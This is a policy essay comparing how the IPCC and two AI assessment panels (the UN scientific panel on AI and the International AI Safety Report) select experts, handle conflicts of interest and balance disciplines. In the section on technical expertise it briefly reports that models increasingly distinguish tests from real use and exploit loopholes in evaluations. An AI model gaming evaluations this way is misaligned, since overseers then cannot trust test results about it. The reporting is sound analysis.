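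*Order of scientific assessment*, a scholarly chapter on how the IPCC nominates and selects authors, makes a different criticism. It argues that relations between authors reflect the social order of science and wider patterns of economic and cultural dominance. If so, a bureau can follow every rule and still reproduce those patterns, because some countries train and fund far more of the people who look qualified.

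Tandon's figures give this criticism some support. Half of the seventh assessment's authors are citizens of countries in the Global South, which Tandon defines as Africa, Asia without Japan, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. Only 42% work at institutions there, though that is a record for an IPCC assessment. IPCC scientists told Carbon Brief, the climate news site that published the analysis, that experts from the Global South often find it easier to apply through an institution in the North. Europe has more than 200 authors and Africa about 70.

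A country's total can change a great deal depending on whether authors are counted by workplace or citizenship. Of the 59 authors who work in the United Kingdom, 28 are citizens of other countries. Saudi Arabia has 13 authors by workplace but only five by citizenship. The same choice probably explains why Tandon counts 90 countries where the IPCC counts 111.

But the authors are spread across many institutions. Nineteen institutions have at least five authors each, and together they account for 126 authors, less than a fifth of the total. Headcounts cannot settle the argument, because they don't show whose view prevails when a chapter team disagrees. The share of women more than doubled over two assessments, though, so the membership can change quickly.

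### Line-by-line approval

Governments take part again at the end of the process, when IPCC procedures give them three ways to endorse a text. The Summary for Policymakers at the front of each volume needs "approval", which means that governments have discussed and agreed it line by line. The chapters behind it need only "acceptance", which means that governments consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced without having gone through each line. The longer part of the Synthesis Report, which draws the volumes together, needs "adoption", an intermediate form in which governments endorse the text section by section.

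The co-chairs of the working group draft the summary. Experts and governments comment on the draft, and governments then comment in writing on the revised version. Finally, government delegates go through it at a session open to all member states. This takes time even when the text is short. For the Synthesis Report, the procedures allow five to seven working days to approve a summary of five to ten pages and adopt 30 to 50 pages of longer text.

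The summary that delegates approve must be consistent with the factual material in the chapters, and the coordinating lead authors advise on whether it is. A government may succeed in softening or removing a sentence, but it should not be able to insert one that the chapters contradict. After a working group has accepted the chapters, the lead authors may still alter them to match the approved summary, provided that they list the changes in writing.

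Oweke reports for the Council on Foreign Relations that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Most of the bargaining affects the part of the report that busy officials are most likely to read. But governments that have agreed to every line will find it awkward to dispute the text later.

### The argument for an IPCC for AI

The main argument for copying the IPCC is that AI, like climate change, creates risks that cross borders, and governments would find it easier to act together if they shared an account of the evidence. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) explored a "Commission on Frontier AI" that would bring experts together to build consensus on opportunities and risks, with the IPCC as one possible model.

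Bengio was one of the paper's 11 authors. Five others worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, or had a contract with OpenAI, which matters because the paper recommends choosing experts "who work at the cutting edge of technological development". Even so, Ho and colleagues doubted that a commission with broad political representation could build scientific consensus effectively, though they thought the aim worthwhile in most circumstances.

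People who doubt that AI panels should copy the IPCC cite differences between AI and climate change. The IPCC's method works best when it can assess a large public literature, when findings stay valid for years, when the industries under assessment do not control the evidence, and when governments are willing to approve a text together.

### Is there a mature public literature?

Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI. For comparison, they cited a recent IPCC assessment by 234 scientists from 66 states that drew on 14,000 papers. They also saw a political danger in this, because if states nominate the experts, as they do at the IPCC, there will be no robust discipline like climate science to buffer the panel against political interests.

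The IPCC's selection method is also harder to use in a young field. A bureau can use publications and citation measures when most of the relevant experts have published on the subject for decades. In AI, the same measures would favour established machine-learning researchers, regardless of what they knew about risk, over people who have recently begun to test whether models can escape human control.

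The IPCC's rules on sources would also be awkward for an AI panel. The IPCC gives priority to peer-reviewed work and allows reports from governments, industry and research institutions if authors check their quality. It excludes blogs, social media and personal communications, and generally treats newspapers and magazines as invalid sources of scientific information. The Safety Report could cite a company's blog post on a dangerous capability, which the IPCC's rules would forbid.

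Supporters of the model reasonably reply that an assessment body can help a field mature. Ho and colleagues suggest that it could hold conferences, publish research agendas and write a common conceptual framework, as the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity (IPBES) did. A panel can also report that evidence is weak. IPCC authors, for example, must use standard terms for uncertainty that reflect the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement in the literature. There has also been enough research to fill two full editions of the Safety Report. A thin literature is therefore a poor reason not to assess AI, though it probably means that an AI panel's findings will carry less weight than the IPCC's, however carefully the panel's members are chosen.

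### Does the field change slowly enough?

The schedule of the IPCC's seventh assessment would be far too slow for AI. The call for authors opened in March 2025, and the first volumes should appear from mid-2028. On the same schedule, an AI panel's account of the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would reach governments about two years after the event, whereas the UN Panel published its brief on the break-in within months.

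Part of this time goes to review. The IPCC normally gives experts eight weeks to comment on a first draft, then gives governments and experts at least eight more to comment on a second. Those 16 weeks alone would have taken up nearly all of the roughly four months between the UN Panel's first meeting and its preliminary report.

Selection is much quicker. Working Groups II and III opened their call for authors on 7 March 2025 and had chosen their teams by 2 July, less than four months later. The UN took longer to fill its 40 seats. An AI panel could therefore choose authors the way the IPCC does without adopting its overall pace.

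The IPCC has shorter formats, but they are still slow by the standards of AI. Its special report on cities had its first author meeting in March 2025 and is due for publication in March 2027. Its technical papers go through shorter reviews but may only use material already in IPCC reports, so they would be no help with a new kind of incident.

Ho and colleagues concluded that the pace of AI may call for more nimble and less institutionalised advisory panels. A defender of the IPCC can answer with Oweke's point that long cycles allow extensive review, so the final reports stand up to scientific scrutiny. Oweke also notes that the UN Panel's thematic briefs receive less scrutiny than its annual reports. The sensible compromise is to publish at both speeds and tell readers which kind of document they are reading. Both AI panels already publish at two speeds, with full reports and shorter updates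 or briefs.

### Who holds the evidence?

Oil and coal companies have an interest in what the IPCC finds but cannot withhold the temperature record, whereas an AI company can withhold test results on an unreleased model. Ho and colleagues warn that independent safety researchers may struggle to get adequate access to models and that firms may restrict access to protect proprietary information. Oweke notes that industry also funds much of the published research, and that this favours work on commercial applications over work on the consequences for society.

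Under the IPCC's procedures, people other than the author can look at the evidence. Authors who use a source that is not publicly or commercially available must send a copy to the support staff. The co-chairs give it to any reviewer who asks during the review, and the secretariat stores it after publication. Test results that a company showed to one author in confidence would not meet this standard.

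The rule could encourage some AI companies to disclose more. If a panel refused to rely on anything its reviewers could not see, companies that wanted their safety work to count would have a reason to publish it. But a company with reassuring results would gain from releasing them, while one with alarming results might prefer to stay out of the assessment. The panel would then see a selected sample, which strict rules on sources would not correct. A law could compel companies to disclose their results, but neither the IPCC's procedures nor a better choice of authors can.

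### Would governments approve the text?

Both AI panels have so far chosen not to require governments to approve their findings. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a loose link to governments during the negotiations on the UN Panel, while the Global North opposed any channel for government influence.

Ho and colleagues see some merit in the IPCC's approach if legitimacy is the main concern. States help word the summary, and requiring it to be consistent with the underlying report protects the science.

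This protection, however, depends on how clearly the evidence in the chapters supports one conclusion. When thousands of papers agree, authors can tell a delegate that the evidence does not support a proposed change. Published experts disagree about both the evidence and the conclusion on loss of control over AI, so a delegate could find respectable support for many different wordings. States with large AI companies would also have a direct interest in the wording of sentences about those companies' models.

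A right of approval also does not guarantee that a government stays involved. The United States withdrew from the meeting in Hangzhou in February 2025, and Tandon describes disruption to the usual federal process for nominating authors. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a federal agency, had eight authors in the sixth assessment and has one in the seventh, who was due to retire in April 2025. Even so, 55 of the authors work in the United States, more than in any country except the United Kingdom. American scientists could still take part after their government pulled back, probably because other bodies could also nominate them. For AI panels, several routes to nomination look more useful than line-by-line approval.

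### What AI panels could copy

The IPCC's reporting on selection would be the easiest of its practices to adopt. Each bureau must tell the member governments how it chose the authors and how far it met the criteria, and it publishes figures for both the nominees and the people selected. The UN could do the same for its 2,600 applicants without naming any of them. Readers would then know, for instance, whether the panel has so many computer scientists because most applicants were computer scientists or because the selectors preferred them. The Safety Report has no open call, but its Chair could explain which subjects each writer was recruited to cover.

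Agreeing on an outline before choosing authors would also help. But if UN member states agreed on the outline, as member states do at the IPCC, they could leave out a risk that embarrassed them, and no author could put it back. A panel might avoid this by letting its existing members draft the outline for their successors. Review editors would be simpler to introduce, because they only need to be people who did not write the text and who have the authority to ask why a comment was ignored.

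The UN Panel's small size limits what it can copy from the IPCC. The seventh assessment has about 15 authors and review editors for each of its 45 chapters, so a single chapter can combine several disciplines, regions and levels of experience. The UN Panel has 40 members for seven domains, or fewer than six per domain if each member covers only one. One member may have to be the panel's only economist, one of its few Africans and a newcomer to assessments at once. The IPCC's lead authors fill gaps in their own knowledge by enlisting contributing authors, who are named in the report. If the UN Panel named the outside experts its members consult, readers could see whose knowledge had filled the gaps.

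## Who has the power to appoint

At the IPCC, governments elect the bureau that chooses the authors, so the bureau answers to many states. Neither AI panel has an elected bureau. UK ministers appointed one scientist to chair the Safety Report and let him choose the writers, while UN officials drew up a list of 40 names and put it to the General Assembly. Whoever makes the appointments also decides in practice who counts as an expert, because the seats have to be filled even if the arguments about expertise are unresolved.

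### Four ways to fill a seat

States nominate the members of the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel. This keeps the governments that are supposed to use the report connected to it, since ministers can hear about a draft from someone they chose. But a government can also nominate someone for their loyalty, pass over a critic or stop taking part.

According to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated experts for the first full edition. Bengio and colleagues name 29 countries for the 2026 edition, among them China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Ukraine and six members of the EU, but not the United States. They introduce their list with the word "including", so an omission does not prove that a country has left, though a single departure would account for the fall from 30 to 29.

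Mila's announcement also describes the first edition's team as 96 experts whom these governments and organisations nominated. This overstates the role of governments, which nominate only the members of the advisory panel.

A chair can recruit quickly, choose people who will work well together and refuse a government that wants its own person in the writing group. But the search depends on whom the chair and his circle know. Under the Safety Report's rules, an unknown researcher has no way to apply, and outsiders cannot find out whom Bengio considered and rejected.

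An open call reaches people no chair has heard of, and they can apply without their government's permission. Two Americans, the data-mining specialist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer, serve on the UN Panel even though their government voted against the list.

The weak point of an open call is the review of candidates. Three UN bodies reviewed the 2,600 candidates, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Secretary-General António Guterres called the review independent. It may have been independent of member states, but Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes UN entities with mandates on AI as competing for influence and shrinking donations. Officials in that position could favour candidates whose work suits their own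 programmes. Without published scores, outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

Election by scientific peers gives the decision to the people best able to judge research. National academies choose their fellows this way, but of the two AI panels, only the UN Panel holds such an election, and only for its co-chairs. Voters tend to prefer people like themselves, so a field with few voters can expect few seats, although the UN Panel's members, most of them from technical fields, elected a journalist as one co-chair. A larger problem is that somebody would have to decide who could vote. If the voters were the people who publish at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, a scholar of childhood such as Livingstone would have little chance of being elected.

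### How the UN wording changed

Spain and Costa Rica facilitated the 2025 negotiations on the UN Panel. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, describe a two-tier "zero draft" of 19 March. The General Assembly would have elected a 40-member advisory committee, whose members served in their personal capacity, and the Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts and both chairs. Later drafts replaced the two tiers with a single panel of 40 and let its members elect their own co-chairs, so the Secretary-General would no longer appoint the chairs.

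Governments still had to agree on who could put names forward. Oweke recalls that his bloc of developing countries wanted governments to have a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries generally opposed government influence. This is one side's account, but successive drafts of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* fit it well. The table tracks five points from revision 2 to the resolution the Assembly adopted in August.

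| | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations by member states | "Due consideration" | "Due consideration" | No mention | "Due consideration" |
| Candidates from developing countries | No separate mention | No separate mention | Secretary-General must take them into account | Secretary-General must take them into account |
| Maximum of two members | No limit | Per nationality | Per affiliation | Per nationality and per affiliation |
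| UN employees | No rule | May not serve | May not serve | May not serve |
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Voluntary | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |

Revision 4 comes closest to the richer countries' position. In that draft of the United Nations resolution, the drafters removed the reference to nominations by member states and added a reference to candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development. Developing countries could have expected seats under this wording, but their governments would have had no recognised role in filling them. The final resolution contains both clauses, which looks like a compromise, although the drafts do not record which delegation asked for which change.

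Developing countries did not gain much from the "due consideration" requirement. The Secretary-General must look at a government's nominee, but he may choose someone else, and the resolution reserves no seats for nominees.

A cap on nationality restrains large states but not large employers, which need a cap on affiliation. Revision 3 of the United Nations text would have allowed ten employees of one multinational company to serve together, provided they had five nationalities between them. Revision 4 would have allowed ten Americans from ten universities, but Resolution 79/325 rules out both groups.

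At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides the rules of procedure. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the UN Panel and settled for a vague resolution, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work out the rules. Choosing the members is therefore the last formal decision governments make before an assessment appears, which helps explain why they argued so hard over a few words about nominations.

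### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly can fill posts without a vote, and did so for another UN body at the start of the meeting where it appointed the AI panel. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 states voted for the list, the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Supporters included Russia, China, and American allies in Europe and Asia.

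The United States objected mostly to the UN having a panel at all, rather than to who was on the list. Its representative called the panel and the linked global dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Associated Press also quotes her as refusing to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. No method of appointment could answer an objection to the panel's existence. The objection also came late, since the Assembly had created the panel by consensus less than six months earlier.

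Her one complaint about selection was that the UN had chosen the members in a "nontransparent way". The complaint has some merit, because a government that distrusted the list had no scores to check it against. It applies at least as strongly to the Safety Report, whose Chair chooses writers without publishing even how many people he considered.

Ukraine objected to one expert, whom Russia had nominated. Its representative expressed "serious reservations" and alleged that the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, which he said raised a potential conflict of interest. The Associated Press identifies the expert as Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation and ethics. Ukraine otherwise supported the panel and had joined a statement by the EU and other countries welcoming it.

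The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so a delegation could not reject one member without withholding its support from the other 39. Revision 2 had called for a "closed list". Later drafts dropped the word "closed", but the vote had the same effect. Voting on each name would have let Ukraine object more precisely, but it would also have let any majority remove a scientist whose findings it disliked. That seems the greater danger for a panel whose authority depends on independence from states.

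Members serve in their personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. This legal status does not guarantee that a member will speak freely, especially one who works for a state institution. As a partial remedy, the UK's representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed. Readers could then compare any member's conduct with that standard, regardless of who had nominated the member.

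### One scientist with several posts

The Safety Report depends far more on one person. In an April 2025 procurement notice, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025), *International Resource*, described Bengio as a "direct Ministerial Appointment" whose term the Secretary of State had agreed to extend by 12 months. The department confirmed his powers as Chair over the report's scope and choice of writers, and asked him to promote the report to policymakers and the media. The notice's account of his appointment does not mention the states that nominate the Expert Advisory Panel.

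The notice announced a £720,000 contract, awarded without competition, for Mila, the institute Bengio founded. Mila was to find, employ and pay the people who would produce the 2026 edition, from technical writers to proofreaders. The department approached nobody else because it wanted the writers to be accountable to Bengio, and thought a contract with his organisation would create a direct link between them. It also wanted a supplier with specialist knowledge, and described Mila as having the largest concentration of academic researchers in deep learning, the technique behind most current AI.

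In May the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology confirmed the award, for work between 3 June 2025 and 31 March 2026. The UK government had already awarded Mila £200,000 in August 2024 for the previous edition, also without a call for competition, saying that only Mila could supply the services.

The reasoning is practical but somewhat circular. Once ministers had chosen Bengio as chair and decided that the writers should answer to him, his institute was the obvious employer, which largely settled who would get the contract. The department claimed that no other organisation could have provided the same accountability, but this is difficult to test because it invited no rival bids. Only one of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition gives Mila as an affiliation, however, so the contract did not fill the writing team with Bengio's colleagues.

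According to the April notice, the department had prepared a conflicts assessment, as procurement law requires. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a commentary on Bengio's appointments, reports that a member of the House of Lords, the UK's upper chamber, asked the government to publish the assessment or a summary. A minister replied that the law requires only confirmation that an assessment took place. The public therefore knows that officials considered conflicts of interest, but not which ones or what they decided.

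Besides co-chairing the UN Panel, Bengio sits on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act and chairs the group that advises the Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to Kahl. He is also co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop AI that is safe by design. LawZero (2026) lists Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, among its directors.

The post of Yoshua Bengio's that has drawn the most pointed questions is his seat on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) quotes the announcement that names him as a member. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the project and says the fund is worth more than £27 million. The institute chose 60 of the more than 800 teams that applied in the first round, including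 one from LawZero, which Bengio founded.

In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what LawZero had received and what part the advisory board had played. According to Kahl, the government answered that the grant is worth up to £697,756 over 21 months, covers staff costs and overheads, and goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally. The government also said that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". This is consistent with the institute's description of the process, in which expert reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the full proposals.

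On this evidence, it would be wrong to say that Bengio helped to award public money to his own organisation, but it is unclear whether he influenced the competition at an earlier stage. The project's advisers are supposed to guide its research focus, and a person who helps to set a fund's priorities can favour some applicants without seeing any applications. The institute published its first call for proposals on the day it announced the board, so the board could have shaped that call only if officials had consulted its members beforehand. The question in the Lords also covered declarations of interests and recusal (an expert's withdrawal from a decision because of a conflict of interest), but the answer addressed neither. Kahl stresses that this does not mean there were none, and he presents the gaps as questions for the institution, not as allegations against Bengio.

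The UK government has published recusal terms in another case. Matt Clifford, who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, took a job at the AI company Anthropic in 2026. The science minister Chris McDonald (2026) set out the terms for Clifford's last weeks as chair in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Clifford had to stay out of discussions and decisions that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic, and ARIA had to report every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford's position was more sensitive than Bengio's, because Clifford chaired a body that makes funding decisions, while Bengio advises one. But the letter shows that a government can explain such arrangements without revealing much about anyone's private affairs.

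Kahl is more concerned that each institution checks only its own decision. A procurement official looks at a contract, a grant panel at an application and an appointments committee at a candidate, so all three may follow their rules while nobody considers how one expert's roles interact. He wants each institution to consider an expert's other posts when they are relevant to the task it is assigning, but he does not propose a global supervisor of experts.

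A long list of appointments can also make a scientist look more widely endorsed than he is. When the UK appointed Bengio, it cited his seat on a UN advisory board among his credentials. Kahl connects this with what the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect, in which recognition leads to more recognition. Goldman's point about followers also applies, because a body that appoints someone because of an earlier appointment adds little evidence of its own. It is unknown whether this happened in Bengio's case, and several institutions may have reached the same conclusion about a distinguished scientist.

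### The case for relying on one eminent scientist

Speed is one of the best reasons to give one person so much power. Bengio published an interim report about six months after the Bletchley summit. The UN took from late September 2025 to mid-February 2026 just to collect applications and appoint its panel's members. Findings in this field can go out of date within months, so a slow appointment can make a report much less useful.

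A famous chair can also attract people who might turn down a ministry. Bengio's senior advisers for 2026 include two Nobel laureates, Hinton and Acemoglu. LawZero, his own organisation, describes him as the most-cited living scientist in any field, and few people would dispute his eminence. His reputation also gives the report some protection from its sponsor, the UK government. His career does not depend on its approval, and his resignation would embarrass ministers if they tried to change a finding.

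Readers also know whom to hold responsible for the Safety Report, because Bengio and colleagues assign the Chair "ultimate responsibility" for it. On a 40-person panel, any member can blame the others for a poor passage.

These are mostly arguments for having a strong editor, and someone else could choose the editor's critics. Bengio appoints both the writers and the senior advisers who comment on their draft. The state nominees are the only reviewers certainly chosen by someone else, and they may give only technical feedback. Bengio is eminent in machine learning, which is little help in judging which economist or sociologist would write the best chapter on work or human autonomy. If he misjudges the balance of a subject, few people in the process are well placed to correct him, and as co-chair of the UN Panel he could repeat the mistake in the other major assessment.

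Kahl found no renewal of Bengio's term as Chair after 31 March 2026. The report will be hard to hand over to another scientist because its staff, its contract and much of its authority come from him.

### Other designs

In an April 2025 paper from an AI governance programme at Oxford University, Morse and colleagues proposed separate bodies for governments and scientists. The General Assembly would elect 40 member states to three-year terms on an advisory council. One option was to reserve three or four seats for each region and leave the rest open, with a convention that the leading AI countries would always be members. A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts would oversee four working groups and write the annual report.

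The UN's technology office would screen applicants for the expert committee and draw up a slate, which the council of states would have to approve. Current employees of a government or company could not serve, nor could anyone who received significant consulting fees from one, but former employees could. The plan also ties some seats to subjects, such as AI risk or access to AI, so selectors, like an IPCC bureau, would know which subjects those members needed to cover.

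This separation would have made it much clearer who represents a state. Ukraine and Russia could have had their argument in the council, and no member of the expert committee would have been working for either government. But any state in the council could also have added a footnote of dissent to the text, and a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 states, could have changed the wording against the experts' wishes. Morse and colleagues chose this threshold so that one government could not hold up a report, as it can when the IPCC seeks consensus.

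The 36-state council of the International Civil Aviation Organization appoints its expert commission, and the 35-state board of the International Atomic Energy Agency approves updates to safety standards. Neither is a close precedent for a vote on scientific findings. States have to live with a safety standard, so it is reasonable for them to vote on it, but their votes cannot make a statement about the evidence more accurate.

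The power to appoint experts can be separated from the power over what they write, however. A council of states could approve the experts, with a published reason for each choice, and then have no say over the text. That would keep the present UN system's independence after appointment and answer the complaint about transparency. Similarly, the countries participating in the Safety Report could jointly choose its Chair for a fixed term, and someone other than the Chair could appoint the senior advisers. Both decisions could be made between editions, so neither would have to slow the writing.

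## Balance between machine learning and other disciplines

Whoever appoints a panel also has to decide how many seats go to machine learning and how many to law, economics, sociology, philosophy and other subjects. Neither the UN resolution nor the Safety Report's rules set a share for each field, so the membership lists are the only guide to what the selectors considered a good balance.

### Disciplines and schools of thought

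A discipline gives people methods and standards of evidence, while a school of thought is a shared view of which problems matter and what is likely to happen. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, helped make extinction by AI a subject of research, and Aleksandra Korolova, a computer scientist on the UN Panel, studies the effects of AI on society. Neither fits the stereotype that technical people worry about extinction and social scientists about discrimination, which makes it easy to confuse discipline with school of thought in AI.

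In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe two schools. AI safety researchers concentrate on keeping very capable systems under control, while AI ethics researchers concentrate on fairness, accountability and harms that people already suffer. Ethics researchers argue that work on unlikely catastrophes draws money and talent away from addressing harms to marginalised groups. Safety researchers reply that engineers cannot build "justice" into a model unless someone defines it more specifically.

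A panel could include a computer scientist, an economist, a lawyer and a philosopher who all regard loss of control as the main danger. It would appear well balanced across disciplines but represent only one school of thought. The UN Panel's selection criteria, unlike the IPCC's, do nothing to prevent this.

### The UN Panel by field

The biographies on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's website are short, but they allow a rough count. The totals below are the author's own count, made under two rules:

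- Under the strict rule, members belong to the field of the main work that their biography describes.
- Under the generous rule, members move out of computing if their biography mentions any post, training or earlier career in another field.

"Computing" here includes AI, data science, engineering and the study of how people interact with computers.

| Field | Strict rule | Generous rule |
|---|---|---|
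| Computing and AI | 34 (85%) | 28 (70%) |
| Social sciences, humanities, law, governance and journalism | 4 (10%) | 8 (20%) |
| Natural sciences and medicine | 2 (5%) | 4 (10%) |

The four people in the middle row under the strict rule are Ressa, Livingstone, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh and Andrei Neznamov. Neznamov's biography lists posts in AI governance and ethics but no discipline. The two natural scientists are the physicists Demirköz and Román Orús.

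Six borderline cases account for the difference between the columns. Korolova holds a joint post in computer science and public affairs at Princeton. Hoda Heidari works in Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science and is also affiliated with Heinz College, its public policy school. Leslie Teo leads work on a language model in Singapore and used to be chief economist of GIC, a state investment fund. Martha Palmer works in computer science and linguistics. Bilal Mateen trained as a physician. Awa Bousso Dramé is an AI scientist whose company, CoastGIS, appears from its name to work in geography. The generous rule is probably too broad in Palmer's case, since her lifetime achievement award came from an association for computational linguistics.

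Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, also counted the members and found a "clear bias towards computer science and engineering". He lists two physicists and one member each for philosophy, environmental sciences, psychology, English, law and medicine. If he placed everyone else in computing or engineering, his total for those fields is 32, between the strict and generous totals. His list includes English but not journalism, so he may have classified members by what they studied rather than what they do now.

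None of the biographies lists sociology, anthropology, political science or history as a member's field, and only Teo's lists economics. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's description of its members as experts "from all regions and disciplines" is therefore an exaggeration.

The wording of the invitation may have contributed to this. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* asked for expertise in AI, applied AI and "related fields", which included ethics, public policy, international law and the effects of AI on society and the economy. It mentioned "social sciences" only once, in a list of subjects to which people apply AI. A sociologist who studies AI was eligible, but might have concluded from the call that the UN wanted people from other fields.

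### The Safety Report's writers and advisers

The same count is impossible for the 2026 Safety Report, because Bengio and colleagues list each contributor's institution but seldom a discipline. Of the 33 writers, 14 are affiliated with universities, 12 with think tanks or specialist AI research organisations, four with institutes for computing or AI, and one with a public research funder. The other two are independent.

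An affiliation such as "Harvard University" or "University of Oxford" doesn't identify a writer's department. Even a specialised institute can be a poor guide to a writer's discipline. Prunkl's institute, Inria, specialises in computer science, but she also co-wrote a philosophical analysis of arguments against existential risk from AI, which Roytburg and Miller cite. A strict count by affiliation would put four writers in computing, at least one of them wrongly, and leave most of the others unclassified.

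The senior advisers are better known, so their careers provide some of the missing information about disciplines. At least five of the 24 (21%) come from outside computing: the economist Acemoglu, the sociologist Nelson, the political scientist Helen Margetts, the lawyer Lee Tiedrich, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. This is about the same as the UN Panel's share under the generous rule. But the senior advisers only comment on the text, so their mix of disciplines is weak evidence of the mix among its writers. The secretariat could settle the question by printing a discipline next to each name.

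### The case for more social scientists

When the harm from an AI system depends on how people use it, social scientists have methods for studying that use. Suppose a bank uses AI to predict whether borrowers will repay their loans. A computer scientist can measure how often the predictions are wrong for each group of borrowers. To learn whether loan officers follow the predictions or override them only for certain customers, someone has to interview the officers, watch them work or compare branches.

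These methods have their own standards, and a person who has never used them may struggle to tell a careful interview study from a careless one. This matters for panels that assess existing research. *Is the Panel Fair?* (Baccini and Re, 2024) draws on earlier studies of academic panels, which found that scholars learn how to evaluate work within their own discipline. If one discipline has most of the seats, its members may apply its standards to research from other disciplines without noticing.

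Kherroubi Garcia borrows the philosopher Mary Midgley's image of human life as a huge, badly lit aquarium that people can see only through small windows, and treats each discipline as a window. The comparison gives a good reason to have several disciplines on a panel, but it doesn't help decide how many seats each should get.

Some of the UN Panel's computer scientists study society as well as technology. Rita Orji works on equitable AI, for example, and Juho Kim on how people interact with AI. Such researchers work on relevant subjects, and some may also use social-science methods. But few of them are likely to know how courts, schools or labour markets work as well as the people who study those institutions full time.

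The complaint that ethics researchers are too vague for engineers is weaker for the UN Panel than for a laboratory. The Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, so its members do not have to turn "justice" into a specification. They have to establish who is harmed and how, and social scientists can often do that with concrete evidence, such as wages or refused loans.

A more practical objection is that a panel can consult social scientists without giving them seats. But the people it consults only answer questions that the members have chosen. Some evidence also suggests that members behave differently in mixed groups. Baccini and Re cite a mock-jury experiment in which white jurors made fewer factual mistakes on racially mixed juries than on all-white ones. The experiment only hints that a seat is worth more than a consultation, because it compared juries by race rather than discipline,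 and juries do not review research.

People who want more social scientists on these panels also have to specify which disciplines, because an economist cannot replace a sociologist. Two members each from economics, sociology, political science, law and psychology would take up ten of the UN Panel's 40 seats and still leave out philosophy, history and anthropology.

### The case for a technical majority

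A risk assessment usually has to begin with what AI systems can do and whether their safeguards work. Most economists and lawyers cannot check this for themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so someone who takes a reassuring test score at face value could be badly wrong about a model. The mistake would also affect work in other subjects, such as estimates of job losses, which depend on what AI can do.

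Technical knowledge is also divided among many specialists. The United Nations call lists vision, language, speech, robotics, planning, security, and safety and alignment, among other subfields, and a couple of computer scientists could not cover them all.

These are good reasons to have enough technical members to cover every technical question, but they do not show that a panel of 40 needs 34 of them. With 20 technical seats, the UN could have appointed two specialists in each of ten subfields and still given half the panel to other disciplines.

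A panel with a large technical majority may still lack the technical knowledge it needs. Of the 34 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI who work in computing, only Qinghua Lu and Maximilian Nickel have biographies on the panel's site that mention AI safety or alignment by name. However, Bengio works on both, and other members may also do so without their biographies mentioning it.

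The case for a technical majority is stronger for the Safety Report, which focuses on frontier AI, than for the UN Panel, whose subjects include the economy, human rights and children. A technical share of 85% looks too high for the UN Panel, and even the generous figure of 70% is hard to justify when no member works mainly in economics.

### Stanford's AI100

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) faced the same problem a decade earlier. It began in December 2014 and convenes a new panel about every five years to assess AI and its effects on society. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, recall that the organisers expected to have several years to recruit people from the social sciences and humanities. Within months they decided that AI was entering daily life too quickly for that and shortened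 the schedule.

The first panel had 17 members, all AI experts or "AI-savvy scholars" in law, political science, policy and economics. Grosz chaired the standing committee that oversees the project, and Stone chaired the panel. They admit that, because of the rush, the panel was less diverse in fields and geography than they wanted, and that some readers noticed this.

AI100's organisers first added members from the social sciences and humanities to the standing committee. The committee then received more than 100 workshop proposals and funded two, one on AI predictions of human behaviour and one on AI in caring for people. Two of the workshop organisers, Morgan Currie and Karen Levy, later joined the second panel, according to the lists in AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021). Selectors who know few social scientists could also fund workshops, which would let them see people's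 work before offering them a seat.

The second panel also had 17 members, and its list of disciplines now included sociology. AI100 still promised an "insider's" perspective, but it counted people as insiders if their main work was creating AI algorithms or studying how AI influences society. Sociologists of AI therefore qualified as fully as engineers. But computer scientists have continued to chair the panels. Michael Littman led the second, and Stanford HAI, the institute that runs the study, names Mike Wooldridge as chair for the 2026 report.

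It is hard to say how much difference the new members made. The second panel concluded that computer scientists must work with experts in the social sciences and law (Brown University, 2021). But the first panel, a mostly technical group, had already come to much the same view when it called for more money for interdisciplinary research on AI's social effects.

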